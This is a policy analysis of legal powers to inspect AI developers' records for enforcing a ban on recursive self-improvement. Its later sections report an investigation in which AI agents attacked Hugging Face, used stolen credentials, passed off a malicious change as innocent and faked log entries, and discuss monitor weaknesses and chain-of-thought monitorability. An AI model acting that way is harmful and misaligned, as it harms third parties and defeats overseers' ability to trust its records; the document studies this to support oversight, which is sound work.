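New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes full effect on 1 January 2027. It broadly follows California in requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Registration will give the state a list of declared developers, which a regulator needs before it can inspect anyone. Safety frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so an inspector would still need the company's logs to find out what it did.

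Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require independent audits from 2028. These audits could give an outsider access to development records for the first time under an American statute. How much they would reveal about AI's role in development depends on what the auditor has to certify. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan might read test results and approvals but not AI agents' transcripts. The auditor would have a reason to read the transcripts if the plan limited automated research.

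### Federal requests and voluntary promises

Federal evaluators have access to models mainly because developers allow it. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to major new models before and after release. Such testing can measure a model's skill at AI research, but the evaluators have no general right to see the records of the model's development. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let the evaluators request figures on automation from the same companies.

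The Trump administration has kept to this approach. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The auditor could in principle read everything an inspector would want to see, but the company appoints the auditor, and the accord gives the government no legal right to the findings.

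The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order a company to answer questions in a written report. In an investigation, it can also demand testimony and documents, including documents about unreleased internal models. An FTC official confirmed in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

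The FTC's power to demand records is limited by what it investigates, which is unfair or deceptive conduct and unfair competition. If a developer told customers that people reviewed every change to its models, and its transcripts showed otherwise, the FTC would have grounds to demand those transcripts. It would have a much weaker case against a company that openly automated its research, because no law forbids that.

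The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence, provides broader powers. It allows the government to require reports, inspect a company's books and records, and take sworn testimony, to the extent needed to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including their safety test results and how they protected the model weights. The Department of Commerce proposed making these reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that rule took effect.

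Biden's order shows that the government can seek information about a model while the developer is still training it. Its questions covered the size, security and safety of the training run, and a future order could add questions about which models the developer used in the design. However, it would be unwise to rely on the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, to enforce a ban, because a president who opposed the ban could decline to use it and Congress renews the relevant parts only for limited periods.

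### Records after an incident, and a draft to override state laws

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would create a duty to preserve some records. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order developers to do so.

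The bill would also require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). This would prevent a company from deleting the transcripts of an agent that had attacked somebody. The sponsors' summary does not specify which records developers must keep or for how long. More importantly, because the purpose is to learn from failures, a successful project that broke a ban on recursive self-improvement would leave no "incident" to investigate. The company might have routinely deleted the evidence by the time anyone suspected a breach.

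A different proposal, an industry draft from October 2026, could reduce what governments see. It would override certain state AI laws and prevent the federal government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, described the draft after Amodei's November essay and said it was the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, Common Dreams reported. He took this as evidence that the company wanted as little oversight as possible. In the essay, however, Amodei proposed leaving states "largely free to adopt stronger protections", which suggests the opposite.

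If the draft overrode the reporting duties in California and New York and the audits in Illinois without replacing them, American regulators would lose most of the information they are now entitled to. A federal ban could also override state law, so it would need to preserve those requirements or set stronger ones.

### The powers compared

| Power | Does it reach development records? | Does it cover models used only internally? | Would it reveal AI's part in the work? |
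|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI) | Only a description that the developer writes | Generally not | Partly, for training data |
| EU requests for information (Article 91) | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance | Disputed | Yes, if the Commission asks and the company kept the records |
| EU evaluations (Article 92) | Code, weights and hosting systems | Disputed | Shows what the model can do, but rarely who designed it |
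| California SB 53 | No, only summaries and incident reports | Yes | Only if the developer chose to assess it |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, only safety frameworks and incident reports | To a limited extent | No |
| Illinois SB 315 audits (from 2028) | Possibly | Depends on the scope of the audit | Depends on the scope of the audit |
| Federal testing agreements | No | Before release, with the developer's consent | Shows only what the model can do |
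| White House Accord | No government power | No government power | No |
| FTC investigation | Yes, if relevant to a suspected offence | Yes | Only if the offence concerns it |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the president uses it | Yes | Only if the order asks |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Records of incidents | Not specified in the sponsors' summary | Only for work connected with an incident |

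Governments can use their broadest powers to inspect a company's files only for specific reasons, such as a systemic risk, suspected deception or national defence. A ban would have to give an agency legal authority to inspect the development process itself, so that it could request the transcripts of an ordinary project before anything had gone wrong. The ban would also have to cover every model a developer uses for research, including those it never sells.

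None of the powers in the table requires developers to record which model did which work, and most let developers delete transcripts of routine work. A ban would need to add the record-keeping duties described earlier and, if the rule depended on authorship, a right to question the people who made the decisions.

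## Legal limits on compulsory access in the United States

Congress could probably give inspectors regular access to a developer's records. Under the US Constitution, a company must usually have a chance to contest a demand before it faces a penalty, and the government may have to compensate the company if it makes a trade secret public. It is less clear whether inspectors could arrive without a warrant or stay permanently, or whether courts would uphold a criminal ban whose central term is loosely defined. No court has ruled on such a power over an AI developer, so the best guide is case law on other businesses, namely plumbers, junkyards, hotels and salt producers.

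### Warrants for routine inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the part of a federal statute that let workplace safety inspectors search businesses without a warrant, which is a judge's written permission to search. The case began in September 1975, when an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, but it had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, turned the inspector away because he had no warrant.

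The warrant the Court required is fairly easy to get. Police who want to search for evidence of a crime need probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find it. A safety agency only has to show a judge that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the type of industry and how often inspectors should visit it. The agency can also apply without telling the business, so its inspectors can still arrive unannounced.

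An agency enforcing a ban could therefore plan quarterly inspections of every developer that had carried out a training run above 10²⁵ operations, and ask a judge for warrants based on that plan. It would not need evidence that any of them had broken the law, which is important because most of that evidence would be in the records it wanted to see.

A warrant also limits what can be searched. A suitable scope would be the job scheduler's logs and agent transcripts from March to May. A warrant seems harder to write for an auditor who works inside the company for years and opens whatever looks interesting, so standing access probably needs another legal basis.

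### Closely regulated industries

Some businesses have so little expectation of privacy that inspectors need no warrant. At about noon on 17 November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles he held. He had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from several vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some were stolen. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the state law that allowed the inspection. It set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

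- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute must do the job of a warrant, by telling owners what to expect and limiting the time, place and scope of inspections.

A ban on recursive self-improvement could easily meet the first condition. It could also meet the third if Congress carefully specified which developers inspectors could visit, how often, and which records they could open. The second condition is harder to meet. All three apply only if a court first accepts that AI development is a closely regulated industry.

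In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles rule that required hotels to record their guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the duty to show the records by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral official first. It noted that in 45 years it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, says the decision appears to narrow the exception for such industries.

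The government would have some good arguments for adding frontier AI to the list. The majority distinguished hotels from the four industries partly because hotels are not intrinsically dangerous, and Congress could cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that frontier models are. AI's short history of regulation would not necessarily defeat the argument. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld inspections of stone quarries in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it gave more weight to how pervasive and regular the regulation was than to its age. The inspection rule in *Burger* was only three years old when police used it.

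Developers could reply that the junkyard law built on at least 140 years of junk shop regulation in New York, whereas nobody has ever needed a federal licence to write software. They could also point out that the Court has already rejected the most obvious argument for surprise inspections, that owners given notice would falsify their records. The majority in *Patel* answered that officers who feared tampering could get a warrant without notifying the owner, or guard the records until a hearing.

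Lower courts still decide industry by industry whether a business is closely regulated. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit sent a case about the Kansas Pet Animal Act back to the trial court to determine whether the business was closely regulated and, if so, whether inspections without a warrant were reasonable. Three of the five justices in the *Patel* majority have left the Supreme Court since 2015, so the exception for closely regulated industries could widen again. But a new agency that relied on the exception from the start could lose its main power the first time it was sued.

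### Demands for documents

The agency could avoid most of this uncertainty by demanding the records with an administrative subpoena instead of going on site to collect them. An administrative subpoena is an order to hand over documents, which an agency can issue itself. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, from 1950. The FTC had ordered salt producers to report in detail how they were complying with an earlier decree, and they argued that it had no power to do so. The Court ruled that it did, and that such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency does not need to suspect anybody, and the Court added that even "official curiosity" could be enough.

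Suppose the agency wants the transcript from the night Ana's AI agent tested training schedules. If Congress has told the agency to enforce a waiting period, the inquiry is within its authority. The demand is definite because it specifies a date and a project, and the transcript is relevant because it shows which model did the work. The company could ask the agency to narrow the demand and then ask a judge to cancel it, but it would probably lose.

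A developer would have a better chance of resisting a demand for all its records than a demand for specific ones. In the 1920s the FTC asked tobacco companies for their correspondence with customers. Its demand to American Tobacco covered all letters and telegrams exchanged with its wholesale customers in 1921, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the demand, and in *Morton Salt* it cited the case as an example of a demand that could go too far. A modern equivalent would be a demand for every Slack message sent at Anthropic in a year. Courts have become more generous to agencies since then, but inspectors should still expect to name projects, dates and types of record.

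The meaning of "report" is also limited. One of the salt companies warned that if it lost, the FTC could require car makers to file reports that included automobiles. The Court replied that the FTC's power stopped "considerably short" of that. A developer might similarly argue that a model's weights are its product, not a report, but it could hardly say the same of job logs. A statute could avoid the dispute by expressly requiring access to the weights.

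Subpoenas give notice, and a developer could use the time to alter its files. Lodged fingerprints would largely solve this problem by exposing any change made to a transcript while a judge considered the company's objection, much as a police officer can guard a hotel register during that time. *Patel* also does not prevent Congress from requiring developers to keep the records, because the hotels had not challenged their duty to keep a register and the Court did not rule on it.

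### Access as a condition of a licence

A subpoena obtains one set of documents at a time, whereas the independent auditors Khanna proposes would work inside developers permanently. The best legal basis for that is his planned licensing system, under which developers would have to accept inspection to get permission to train frontier models.

The Supreme Court has approved similar bargains. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), federal agents inspected the shop of a pawnbroker licensed to sell sporting guns. The Court held that a dealer who accepts such a licence knows that the government will inspect his records and stock. Khanna's scheme would regulate developers at least as closely as gun dealers. The agency would issue licences and set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, as Stan reported.

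A licence alone doesn't create consent to inspection. Los Angeles required every business to have one, and the Court in *Patel* gave that no weight. In *Barlow's* the government argued that a firm accepts inspection by taking part in interstate commerce, but the Court dismissed this as fictional because hardly any firm can avoid interstate commerce. If requiring a licence were enough to remove the need for a warrant, Congress could remove it for any trade.

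A 2021 property case, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, is more favourable to the government. The Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property, and owed them compensation, by letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court made an exception for government health and safety inspections. It said the government could normally require access for them as a condition of a licence, if the access is connected with the purpose of the licence and roughly proportionate to it. Without this exception, an auditor with a permanent desk at OpenAI might look like a larger intrusion of the same kind as the organisers' visits.

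The licence-for-access argument therefore looks sound for records of training and AI research, and weaker for a company's lobbying plans or its staff's medical files. Letting the company take a disputed request to a judge before losing its licence would be safest. Nuclear power offers a precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978, as Scher notes.

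Using private auditors would not avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railway companies that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules, because the government had arranged and encouraged the tests. Licence conditions also bind only licensees. If a company had no licence and denied training frontier models, the agency would need a warrant or a subpoena to check.

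### Trade secrets

Developers guard their training methods closely, and under American law a trade secret is a form of property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to give its research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its products. The EPA could then use the data to assess competitors' products and publish some of it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that this use and disclosure could amount to taking property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

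Whether the government owed compensation depended on what the company had been told to expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised confidentiality, so the government would owe compensation if it broke that promise. After 1978 companies knew from the statute how the EPA might use their data, so a company that submitted data in return for permission to sell a pesticide had no claim. Monsanto also could not block the disclosures in advance, because it could sue for compensation afterwards.

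If the same reasoning applied to AI, a developer could not refuse inspectors entry to protect its trade secrets. It would have to let them in and seek compensation for any loss later. There would usually be no loss if the inspectors kept what they read confidential, because the information would still be secret from competitors.

Publication could be expensive for the government. If a training run costs $500 million, a schedule like Ana's that cuts the cost by 4% saves $20 million each time. If an official published the schedule, her company would still save the money, but so would its competitors, and a court would have to put a price on the lost advantage. A statute could reduce the risk by stating in advance what the agency might disclose. How far that would protect the government is uncertain, because in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Court described *Monsanto* as a case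 about dangerous pesticides and refused to extend it to raisins. It is open to argument whether training a frontier model is more like selling pesticides or selling raisins.

The first AI company to test these arguments has had little success so far. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law, arguing that it took trade secrets, compelled speech and was too vague. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that on 4 March the court found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had presented it. The judge accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty,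 which did not help xAI's case.

xAI has appealed, IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports, and a developer with better evidence might do better. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case worth following because companies could reuse its arguments against other AI laws. Confidential inspection would be easier to defend than AB 2013 on this point, since it would not put anything on a public website.

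### How inspectors enter chemical plants

Congress has already written an inspection law for private companies with valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that bans chemical weapons, lets international inspectors visit commercial plants, because some ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. An American statute of 1998 sets out how they get in:

1. The treaty's inspectorate, based in The Hague, tells the US government which plant it wants to visit.
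2. The government notifies the owner in writing and asks for consent. If the owner agrees, no warrant is necessary, according to the U.S. Code's *Sec. 6725* (2012).
3. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant. It gives the judge whatever the inspectorate has supplied about why it chose the plant, and swears to a list of facts, the first of which is that the treaty is in force. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly, under the same section of the U.S. Code.
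4. The inspectors examine the premises and relevant records, within the limits of the warrant. The owner and the government can agree other procedures in advance in a facility agreement, which the U.S. Code allows to replace the standard ones.
5. Anyone who wilfully refuses entry or inspection breaks the law, under a separate section of the U.S. Code.

This procedure applies *Barlow's*, and Congress could copy most of it. The list of facts for an AI inspection might include the size of the developer's largest training run and the date of the last visit. Facility agreements would also suit developers because their computer systems differ considerably.

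Inspections based on suspicion are harder to arrange. The treaty lets one member country demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse. But if the owner of an American site withholds consent, the US government must show probable cause and get a criminal search warrant. Scher notes that no country has yet requested a challenge inspection. An AI agency that suspected an unlicensed company would also need a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, to search its premises without consent.

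To protect business secrets, the 1998 statute bars officials from releasing confidential business information under freedom of information law and makes it a crime for them to disclose it wilfully. It also lets owners sue the United States for compensation if an inspection takes their property. During a challenge inspection, the treaty lets a site remove sensitive papers, cover displays and log off its computers.

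Those last protections would be unworkable in an AI inspection, because an inspector at a logged-off computer would have almost nothing to inspect. Congress also could not copy the statute's rule that inspectors may not examine research data unless the treaty requires it. Chemical inspectors can often do without research data because they can take samples and measure tanks, but for a ban on recursive self-improvement, research data is most of the evidence. Routine treaty inspections are also short, lasting at most 96 hours at plants that handle the second most sensitive class of chemicals. The precedent therefore supports the method of entry better than permanent access to a laboratory's files.

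### Self-incrimination

A developer could not refuse to produce records on the ground that they would prove its guilt. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, but the Supreme Court had confirmed by the time of *Morton Salt* that corporations have no such protection. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule even to two small companies that Randy Braswell effectively owned. When a grand jury demanded their books, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Court made him produce them anyway because he held them on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had produced them.

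Agent transcripts, code histories and work messages on a company's systems are company records, so an employee could not withhold them even if they showed that she had broken the law. This rule does not cover her private diary or her answers to questions. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official had to surrender the union's records if he had them, but did not have to testify about where the missing ones were.

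The privilege against self-incrimination creates a problem for rules that depend on what staff understood. If approving a change without understanding it were a crime, an engineer could refuse to tell an inspector whether she had read it. The agency could compel her to answer by granting immunity, meaning that prosecutors could not use her answers, or any evidence found through them, against her. That may be worthwhile if the agency mainly wants a case against the company. Punishing only the company for failures of understanding would be simpler, because engineers would have less to fear from answering honestly.

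Companies still have attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with their lawyers. A developer could ask its lawyers to assess whether a project complied with the ban and then withhold the assessment. But copying the underlying transcripts to a lawyer would not protect them.

### Code, research and speech

Developers may also argue that a ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Their best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, but the government treated this as exporting a weapon and required a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code could be protected expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case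 but never did so because the government relaxed its rules, so the opinion is influential but not binding.

Other courts have separated what code expresses from what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Another appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to remove it, because the law targeted the unlocking. Such a rule must serve a substantial public interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

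On this view, a training run is mostly conduct, because chips are adjusting weights and nobody is communicating. The government could regulate the run as it regulates a laboratory experiment, even though the scientist may later publish the results. A developer would answer that designing a model involves writing, reading and exchanging ideas, and that many models exist to produce text. Both descriptions are accurate, so much depends on which activity the statute forbids. A limit on the size of training runs would be fairly safe, but a ban on "AI research" that covered discussing or publishing a method would probably fail.

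The waiting period falls between the two. It stops a developer from running a particular program for a particular purpose, which seems like conduct. But it would also stop an engineer from asking a new model a question about training methods and reading the answer. The government's best response is that the rule applies regardless of what the model outputs and ends after 90 days.

Inspections also raise the narrower question of whether a company has to speak against its will. California once required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and give them to the state on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to form and express opinions about harmful content. Inspectors would face less legal risk if they demanded a developer's existing records, such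 as job logs, because handing these over requires no opinion. A compulsory risk assessment like the one Amodei proposes looks more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, although it would concern the dangers of a product rather than of what children might read.

### Vague definitions

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and for officials to apply it consistently. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague. The clause lengthened sentences for offenders whose earlier crimes involved conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime, estimate its risk and decide whether the risk was high enough, and they kept disagreeing.

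The proposed bans could lead to similar disputes. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Sanders–Casar ban covers systems with the capacity to overthrow governments, so a prosecutor might have to persuade a jury that a model had a capacity it had never used. Khanna's phrase about AI that human beings no longer train is also hard to apply, because an engineer who approved an agent's code without reading it could not tell from it whether she was committing a crime.

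Courts tolerate some vagueness in rules for businesses. The village of Hoffman Estates in Illinois required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop complained that it couldn't tell which of its goods were covered. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1982, reasoning that businesses can plan ahead and ask the authorities for clarification, and that a requirement of intent makes a vague rule fairer. A company whose AI agents plainly built a successor without human help might also struggle to challenge the law for being unclear in other cases, though *Johnson* shows that a vague law can be struck down even if it clearly covers some conduct.

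Congress could require proof that a defendant knew what the AI was doing and let developers ask the agency for a ruling before they start a project. It could also leave the detailed definition to the agency, but would have to do so explicitly. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law merely because the wording is ambiguous.

The more reliable solution is to keep words like "self-improving" out of the criminal provisions. The statute could use them in its statement of purpose and attach the penalties to specific acts, such as using a model for research 30 days after its training ended when the law requires a 90-day wait.

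## Who reads the records: investigators, automated review and embedded auditors

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers read the logs of OpenAI's agents to find out how the agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had invited the researchers, and the records were mostly genuine, so the case gives a fair idea of what investigators can learn from records when neither access nor falsification is a major obstacle.

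### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. The three could request more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model behind most of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

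One person spending a minute on each message and file would need about 29 forty-hour weeks to read those alone. The transcripts are far longer, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 60 working years. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Those agents could in principle process all the transcripts in under seven minutes at the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute.

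The team found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers worked out the order of events over several days and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that scored their test worked. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The results suggested that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. An inspector enforcing a ban could use the same test on any two records that should match.

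The researchers did not know why so many agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though they suspected some outside process had shut them down. They estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out that an agent had successfully altered its logs afterwards.

The return visits made a large difference. OpenAI had planned for two days, and for the first two visits the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their draft reports, the researchers pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied a much broader set. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have rested on the transcripts OpenAI had selected. A statute should therefore let inspectors come back and choose the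 search terms.

An inspector enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement would have a harder job than METR, which knew what had happened and roughly when, and had agreed seven specific questions with OpenAI. METR's investigation did not cover whether the internal model might have contributed to later products, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained and used that model. An inspector would need to know these things first. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed a fuller kind of investigation in July, which would try to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, and had acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

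### Automated review and its false alarms

Scher proposes that an AI screen all the code at a regulated developer, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors would see only the findings relevant to the rule. In Ana's case, the software might report that a model younger than 90 days had launched 200 training jobs, without revealing the schedule that the jobs were testing. This would protect the company's secret and save the inspectors nearly all the reading.

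The regulator would need to know that the review covered every file and that the developer had not supplied a cleaned-up copy. To help check this, the reviewing software could compute the fingerprint of each file it read, and the regulator could compare the results with the fingerprints already lodged with it.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because breaches are rare. Suppose a developer makes a million code changes in a year and ten of them break the law. If the software catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the lawful changes, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,100 is a real breach. At half an hour per flag, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours.

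| Share of lawful changes flagged | False alarms | Real breaches among the flags | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 110 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 50 |

The table assumes the software finds nine breaches in every row. In practice, a setting that produces fewer false alarms usually misses more real breaches. A second AI could re-examine the flagged changes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 100 false alarms and eight of the nine breaches would remain flagged. But two AI systems trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

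Developers already face this problem. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week (see the section on development records). At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than 400 full-time readers.

The wording of the law can reduce false alarms more than better software can. If the law imposed a waiting period, an ordinary database search could do most of the checking and would rarely be wrong if the entries were accurate. An AI reviewer would be needed only for jobs the developer had labelled as exempt safety work. If the law instead banned changes that "AI designed", the reviewer would have to make a difficult judgement about each of the million jobs.

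### Whether an AI reviewer can be trusted

The investigation at OpenAI gives some reason for caution about relying on AI analysts. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the most important findings. METR believes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

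The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had described the change as innocent. The analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the researchers to review the incident, suggested that the first had perhaps made too much of it, because the other agents had approved the change. Inspectors could have the same problem with the exemption for safety work, since a reviewer that accepts an agent's account of its own purpose will also accept work falsely labelled as safety research.

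GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. In a post that The Code archived, a participant in the investigation wrote that the team had no strong reason to expect its AI helpers to sabotage the work. The participant expects such incidents to become harder to understand.

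A regulator can measure some of this unreliability by planting breaches and counting how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 80 out of 100, it probably misses about a fifth of breaches of that kind, though the result is weak evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant. METR has done related adversarial testing of developers' own monitoring. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks probing Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood colleague later spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

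Much of what the investigators learned about the agents' motives came from their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it decides what to do. This evidence is useful only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from such records, and OpenAI has reported that it is reduced in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. People are also reading less of what the models produce. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output.

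Inspectors should therefore put more weight on what agents did than on the reasons they gave. Logs of those actions have to come from software the agents cannot alter. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If chains of thought became unreadable, inspectors could still enforce a rule about the dates or sizes of jobs, but they would lose one of the few sources of evidence for enforcing a rule about who had an idea.

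### Auditors who stay

Scher would place full-time auditors at selected AI developers, modeled on the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants. An embedded auditor stays long enough to know which records exist, which teams are starting something new and whom to ask about it, whereas an inspector who visits four times a year has to relearn the company's systems each time.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage, however, because engineers understand well how reactors work. An auditor at an AI developer would monitor methods that change from month to month and produce models whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

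In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators with access like that of its own employees. OpenAI pledged to do the same, and published its principles for outside assessments on 22 September. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. "Employee-like access" needs a definition, because an accountant and an engineer who launches training runs are both employees but can open very different files. A law would have to list the systems an auditor may enter, starting with the job scheduler, the agent transcripts and the code history.

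Employees also can't normally publish what they see. For enforcement, auditors mainly need to be able to report everything to the regulator without the company's approval, even if the public gets a shorter version.

### What eleven weeks inside Anthropic established

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most detailed public example of what extended access can produce. It was not part of the embedded evaluator scheme, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement reported by Chan and Huamani that the work had begun separately and well before it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

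Their main measurement compared how fast Anthropic's best scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR's overall estimate, the rough doubling mentioned earlier, has an even wider range.

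Outsiders could not have produced this result because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The company finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae explains that an earlier estimate, in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz points out that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that a single unusually strong model accounted for the apparent change.

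METR listed several reasons to doubt its own figure. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But the figure could understate future acceleration if Anthropic automates more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

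Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's output is not the same as the company's progress. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

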